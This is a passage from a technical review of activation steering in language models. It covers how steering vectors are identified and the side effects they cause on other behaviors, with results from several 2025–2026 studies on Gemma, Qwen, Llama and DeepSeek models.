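If several vectors have the same effects, someone who only wants more formal text can use any of them. But vectors that have the same effects in testing may differ elsewhere, as (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, −1) did on the second prompt. The tests therefore need to cover the prompts and steering strengths with which the vector will be used.

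### Constraints that could narrow the choice

The earlier version of the paper proposed four additional constraints that could rule out some of the equivalent vectors:

- Independence: concepts vary independently, and at most one follows a bell curve.
- Sparsity: the true vector has only a few nonzero coordinates, and J responds to sparse vectors in a way that lets a researcher recover them.
- Several environments: the researcher compares settings in which different things accompany the concept, and keeps what stays the same. For example, formality may come with jargon in academic writing and with precise wording in contracts.
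- Consistency across layers: the vector at one layer, carried forward through the model, matches the vector found at the next.

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the first three as strong or idealized assumptions. Independence is doubtful for concepts such as formality and politeness. Sparsity is hard to justify in the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no built-in meaning. Using several environments is more practical because it resembles balancing the prompts. However, the version they discuss guarantees recovery only up to an invertible transformation, which can leave concepts mixed.

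Checking consistency across layers can't by itself reveal a null vector v_0, one that has no effect on the output. The check was proposed on the assumption that a vector that is null at one layer will become visible at a later one. But whatever v_0 becomes at the next layer also has no effect on the output, because the signal must pass through that layer to reach the output. The check could still help if the researcher extracts a second vector from natural activations at the later layer and compares the two there.

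## Whether steering one concept leaves others unchanged

Steering a model toward thorough answers may also make it give more examples or admit more uncertainty. Most tests of such side effects cover a few hand-picked behaviors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three models toward many behaviors, one at a time, and measured how each of 67 behaviors changed.

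### Measuring 67 behaviors at once

The behaviors include general habits such as thoroughness and initiative, skills in coding, tutoring and customer support, and safety behaviors such as strictness in refusing requests. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behavior, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a layer near the middle of the model. They counted a behavior as steerable only if its vector reliably changed that behavior's own score, but they still measured side effects on the behaviors that failed this test. Each Gemma model had 52 steerable behaviors, and Qwen2.5-7B had 47.

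A side effect can show up only where the behavior can occur. Persistence in debugging, for example, can't appear in a reply to an upset customer. The 96 test prompts therefore came from six settings, including ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), broken code, angry complaints and questions that might be harmful.

For each vector, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of strengths, negative and positive, at which the text stayed fluent. They generated four answers to every prompt at each of five strengths in that range, or about 128,000 answers per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

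They then fitted a straight line to each prompt's 20 scores for a behavior, with the steering strength α on the horizontal axis. The effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

effect of i on j = w_i × (average slope of j's scores over the 96 prompts)

where w_i is the width of the range of strengths. If α runs from −0.04 to 0.04 and the score rises by 2.5 points per unit of α, the effect is 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2 points. A straight line fitted most of the data well, so Hewitt's abrupt switches between behaviors seem to be uncommon for ordinary vectors at strengths that keep the text fluent.

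### Noise, random directions and length

Because an average slope can differ from zero by chance, Ong and colleagues counted an effect only if its slope was large compared with its variation across prompts, after correcting for the thousands of effects they tested. When they recomputed the results separately for two halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.73 to 0.86.

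In a small test, adding vectors in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The typical significant side effect of steering was 0.20 to 0.25 points, which suggests that such effects don't arise merely because adding any vector disturbs the model.

Answer length is a more serious concern, because a judge may give longer answers higher scores on many behaviors. Ong and colleagues estimated that changes in length could explain 11% to 19% of the variation in the effects. When they subtracted the part of each score that length predicted, the main pattern in the results remained.

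The scores are less certain. A second judge model from another family ranked answers much as the first did, but one of the researchers also rated answers for 15 behaviors and agreed closely with the judge on only four. The results therefore reliably show that steering changes what the judge detects, but they are weaker evidence that people would describe the changes in the same way.

### One main pattern

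Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested effects were significant, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. Most were modest, but 7% to 23% were larger than half a point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine.

A single pattern, elaboration against terseness, explained about 64% of the variance. It treats each side effect as a product:

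effect of i on j ≈ s_i × t_j

Here s_i is how much steering toward behavior i makes answers more elaborate, and t_j is how much behavior j's score rises in more elaborate answers. Steering toward minimal answers has a negative s and giving examples has a positive t, so their product is negative. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward minimal answers did lower the score for giving examples, by 0.92 points.

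The scoring alone does not explain the pattern, since in answers without steering, the largest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. But the 64% figure gives the most weight to the largest effects, and for roughly half of the significant side effects, most of the effect came from something other than elaboration.

### Side effects that differ by direction

Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Nearly all of these reversals remained when Ong and colleagues retested each pair by stricter criteria.

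The elaboration pattern alone could produce such a reversal. Suppose thoroughness has s = 1 and t = 0.5, while disclosing uncertainty has s = −0.5 and t = 0.4. Thorough answers have more room for caveats, so steering toward thoroughness raises disclosure by 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Steering toward disclosure shortens answers and changes thoroughness by −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25.

Researchers often use the cosine between two steering vectors to guess whether steering with one will affect the behavior the other targets. Because cosine is symmetric, it gives the same prediction for the effect in each direction. If the two effects are 0.4 and −0.25, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.075, which has the wrong sign for the negative effect. Any other symmetric measure has the same problem.

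Cosine similarity predicts the effects of steering on other behaviors much less well than its symmetry alone would explain. Ong and colleagues fitted the relationship between cosine similarity and the measured effects on some behaviors, then tested it on others. It explained at most 19% of the variance in any model, and only 1% in Gemma-3-12B. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, and identifying it required the measured effects. A perfect symmetric measure could have explained considerably more, because in most pairs where steering each behavior affected the other, the two effects had the same sign.

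Some researchers check the safety of a new steering vector by comparing it with the model's refusal direction, and they treat a low cosine similarity as reassuring. But Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the vector's effect on refusal.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. Their method has three steps:

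1. For each behavior j, train a linear probe r_j to predict the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the steering layer.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steering layer.
3. Apply W to the steering vector v_i, which estimates how the change will look at the later layer, and read the result with the probe.

The forecast is therefore

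forecast effect of i on j = r_j · (W v_i)

Unlike cosine similarity, this measure uses behavior i's steering vector and behavior j's probe, so swapping the two behaviors gives a different number. Behavior j needs only a probe, so the method also works when nobody can steer that behavior.

In each model, Ong and colleagues flagged the 10% of forecasts with the largest predicted effects. The predicted sign was right for 68% to 78% of these, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. When a flagged effect really was large, the predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time. But the flagged cases included only about a fifth of all large effects.

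The advantage over cosine is smaller than these figures suggest. Cosine got the sign right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance. The new method was clearly better at ranking all of a vector's side effects, but its rank correlations were still only 0.27 to 0.39. Looking up which behaviors usually change most under steering worked better for finding the largest side effects, but this requires earlier steering experiments.

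Much of the remaining error came from the probes. Replacing W's estimate with the actual change in activations hardly improved the forecasts overall. Refitting the probes to the measured effects of other steering vectors helped far more, raising the rank correlation in Gemma-3-4B from 0.33 to 0.65. Evidently, a probe that detects a behavior well in ordinary text is not the best predictor of how steering will change that behavior.

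Because W and the probes come entirely from ordinary text, even moderate success means that side effects partly follow relationships that already exist in the model, rather than being just random damage.

### Steering mathematical concepts

When steering one behavior changes another, it can be hard to tell whether the change is a side effect or part of what the steered behavior means. Mathematical concepts have exact definitions, so their relationships are clearer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) uses a map of 101 mathematical structures that links each one to more general ones. For example, "group" is a parent of "abelian group" because every abelian group is a group.

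Gangloff steered two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using the parent's vector on texts about the child. Each model then processed its own output without steering, and Gangloff projected the average activation onto the vectors of 136 concepts. These projections therefore reflect the text the model wrote, not the vector added during generation.

Steering worked as intended only at moderate strengths. In the larger model, adding the parent's vector raised the parent's reading and subtracting the vector lowered it when the strength α was between 0.15 and 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. The readings of the parent's relatives also changed, though less on average. The parent typically ranked only 17th to 48th among all 136 concepts by how much its reading changed.

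At strengths of 1.3 and above, subtracting the parent concept's vector raised the parent's reading by 28 to 209 standard deviations. The text was incoherent at these strengths, and the readings of all the other concepts rose too. Readings taken when steering is this strong therefore don't measure how much the text is about a concept.

The poor ranking is partly due to the readings themselves. When Gangloff inserted real sentences about the parent into unsteered text, the parent ranked only 44th to 86th. A judge model also detected no increase in the parent concept when steering added the parent's vector, even at moderate strengths. Many of the changes in the readings may therefore correspond to little that a reader would notice.

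How much the child concept moved depended on how Gangloff made the vectors. One version subtracted the average activation on general mathematical text, and the other, called centered, subtracted the average over all the concepts. The table shows the changes, in standard deviations, in the 32-billion-parameter model at α = 0.36.

| Vector | Action | Change in parent | Change in child |
|---|---|---|---|
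| General mathematics subtracted | Add | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Centered | Add | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| General mathematics subtracted | Subtract | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Centered | Subtract | −0.29 | −0.22 |

The first kind of vector contained a component common to nearly all the concepts. At high strengths, this component made the smaller model write strings of words such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let", as if imitating a proof. Centering removed the component. It also removed most of the unwanted change in the child when the vector was added, but much less of that change when the vector was subtracted.

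### Damage to the rest of the answer

Steering can also lower the overall quality of an answer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors, from personality traits to imitations of Marie Curie. On a 0-to-100 scale, steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence. Two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance, and both scored about 88 for coherence.

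These averages include steering strengths that made the text incoherent, so they overstate the side effects of steering at a well-chosen strength. As strength increased, the target trait rose and then declined, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods more fairly by plotting side effects against success at different strengths. It tests 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma-2 models, and combines eleven measures of side effects, such as losses in fluency, mathematical ability and truthfulness. No activation steering method beat prompting at expressing the target concept without also causing larger side effects on average.

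Side effects can also grow on inputs unlike the text used to make the steering vector, even when the intended effect stays the same. In the smaller model, difference-of-means vectors made from English text raised the target concept's score by 0.31 points out of 2, both on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 points on the English prompts and 0.61 on the others, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58.

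General damage to the model doesn't explain all of steering's side effects. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated measures, and Yang and colleagues found that reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. If any disturbance made the model worse, steering in either direction would have worsened its results on these measures.

### Three causes of side effects

At least three things can make a steering vector change a specific concept other than its target. They call for different remedies:

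| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training contrasts | The formal prompts are also more polite than the informal ones | Balance the prompts and see whether the side effect shrinks |
| Overlapping directions | Later layers read politeness with a vector that also picks up formality | Make the steering vector orthogonal to the one that later layers read |
| Links made by later layers | The model has learned that formal letters end politely | See whether politeness is unchanged at the steering layer but changes afterward |

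Several causes can act at once. In the earlier example, unbalanced prompts gave the formality vector v = (1.3, 0.4), which contains 1 unit of formality and 0.5 units of politeness. Suppose a later layer reads politeness by projecting onto a_P = (0.6, 0.8). Steering with v then raises its reading by

0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.1

Of this rise in politeness, 0.5 comes from the prompts and 0.6 from the overlap between formality and politeness. Balancing the prompts would remove only the 0.5. If the model then also used formality as a cue for a polite ending, politeness would rise further.

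The evidence for mixed contrasts is the strongest because researchers have changed the contrasts and observed the effects. Steering weakened when Xenos and colleagues skewed the mix of topics, and centering made Gangloff's vectors more selective. Yuan and Vlachos, whose vector promoted the answer "contradiction", suggest balancing successes and failures within each answer.

Suitable examples may be scarce, though. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes vectors for warmth and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Some training examples meant to show only one of these traits showed both. Making the two vectors orthogonal separated the traits somewhat, but it can't make up for having hardly any examples of warm text that isn't sycophantic.

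Overlap between steering vectors is easy to find. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested whether this overlap causes side effects by making the vectors for five personality traits exactly orthogonal. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. Each number is the difference in a trait's score, on a 1-to-5 scale, between steering up and steering down.

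| Steered trait | Change in target, original vectors | Largest side effect | Change in target, orthogonal vectors | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
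| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The largest side effects stayed about as large as the intended effects, and the text became less fluent. This is good evidence that making steering vectors orthogonal to one another is not enough to prevent side effects. Overlap could still be a cause, because leaving neuroticism unchanged requires the openness vector to be orthogonal to whatever later layers use to read neuroticism, which may differ from the steering vector for neuroticism. The steering was also very strong, and the largest possible difference on this scale is 4, so many scores may have been too close to the limit to show an improvement.

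Side effects between personality traits are sometimes smaller. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model toward nervousness also made it more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18% as large as the increase in nervousness.

No experiment discussed here isolates the links that later layers make between concepts. Mueller and colleagues' steering test comes close, since features changed several concepts even when the sentences used to find them were balanced. But those features might still have overlapped with what later layers read. Ong and colleagues' forecasts also offer some evidence of such links. They were more accurate with the map W than when the probes were applied directly to the steering vector, so what happens between the two layers matters. But W may help mainly by translating between layers that represent the same concepts in different directions. It would also carry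 forward any contamination already in the steering vector, so the improvement doesn't show which of the three causes is responsible.

A more decisive test would combine the remedies by balancing the prompts for both concepts, then making the vector orthogonal to the direction that later layers respond to for the second concept. If steering still changed the second concept at ordinary strengths, nonlinear processing in later layers would be the most likely explanation.

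### Links that belong to the concepts

Even a perfect vector would have some side effects, because they can't be removed without changing the target concept itself. A thorough answer, for example, usually has to be longer because it covers more. Similarly, Ong and colleagues define initiative to include offering suggestions that the user didn't ask for. A minimal answer leaves these out, so steering toward minimal answers would be expected to lower initiative, and it did, by 0.90 points.

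Such links don't seem to explain most of the side effects. Ong and colleagues identified pairs of behaviors that almost never scored high together in unsteered answers. These pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant side effects, about their share of all pairs. But this check covers only behaviors that exclude each other, not those that naturally go together, such as thoroughness and giving examples.

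Prompting is a useful comparison because it can introduce a concept without adding a vector. In Yang and colleagues' smaller model, an instruction to include a concept raised the concept's score by 0.77 points out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.30, probably because working an unrelated concept into an answer takes it away from the question. Difference-of-means steering lowered relevance by almost as much, 0.27, but raised the concept's score by only 0.31. Some loss of relevance may therefore be unavoidable, but steering lost more than twice as much relevance as prompting for each point it added to the concept's score.
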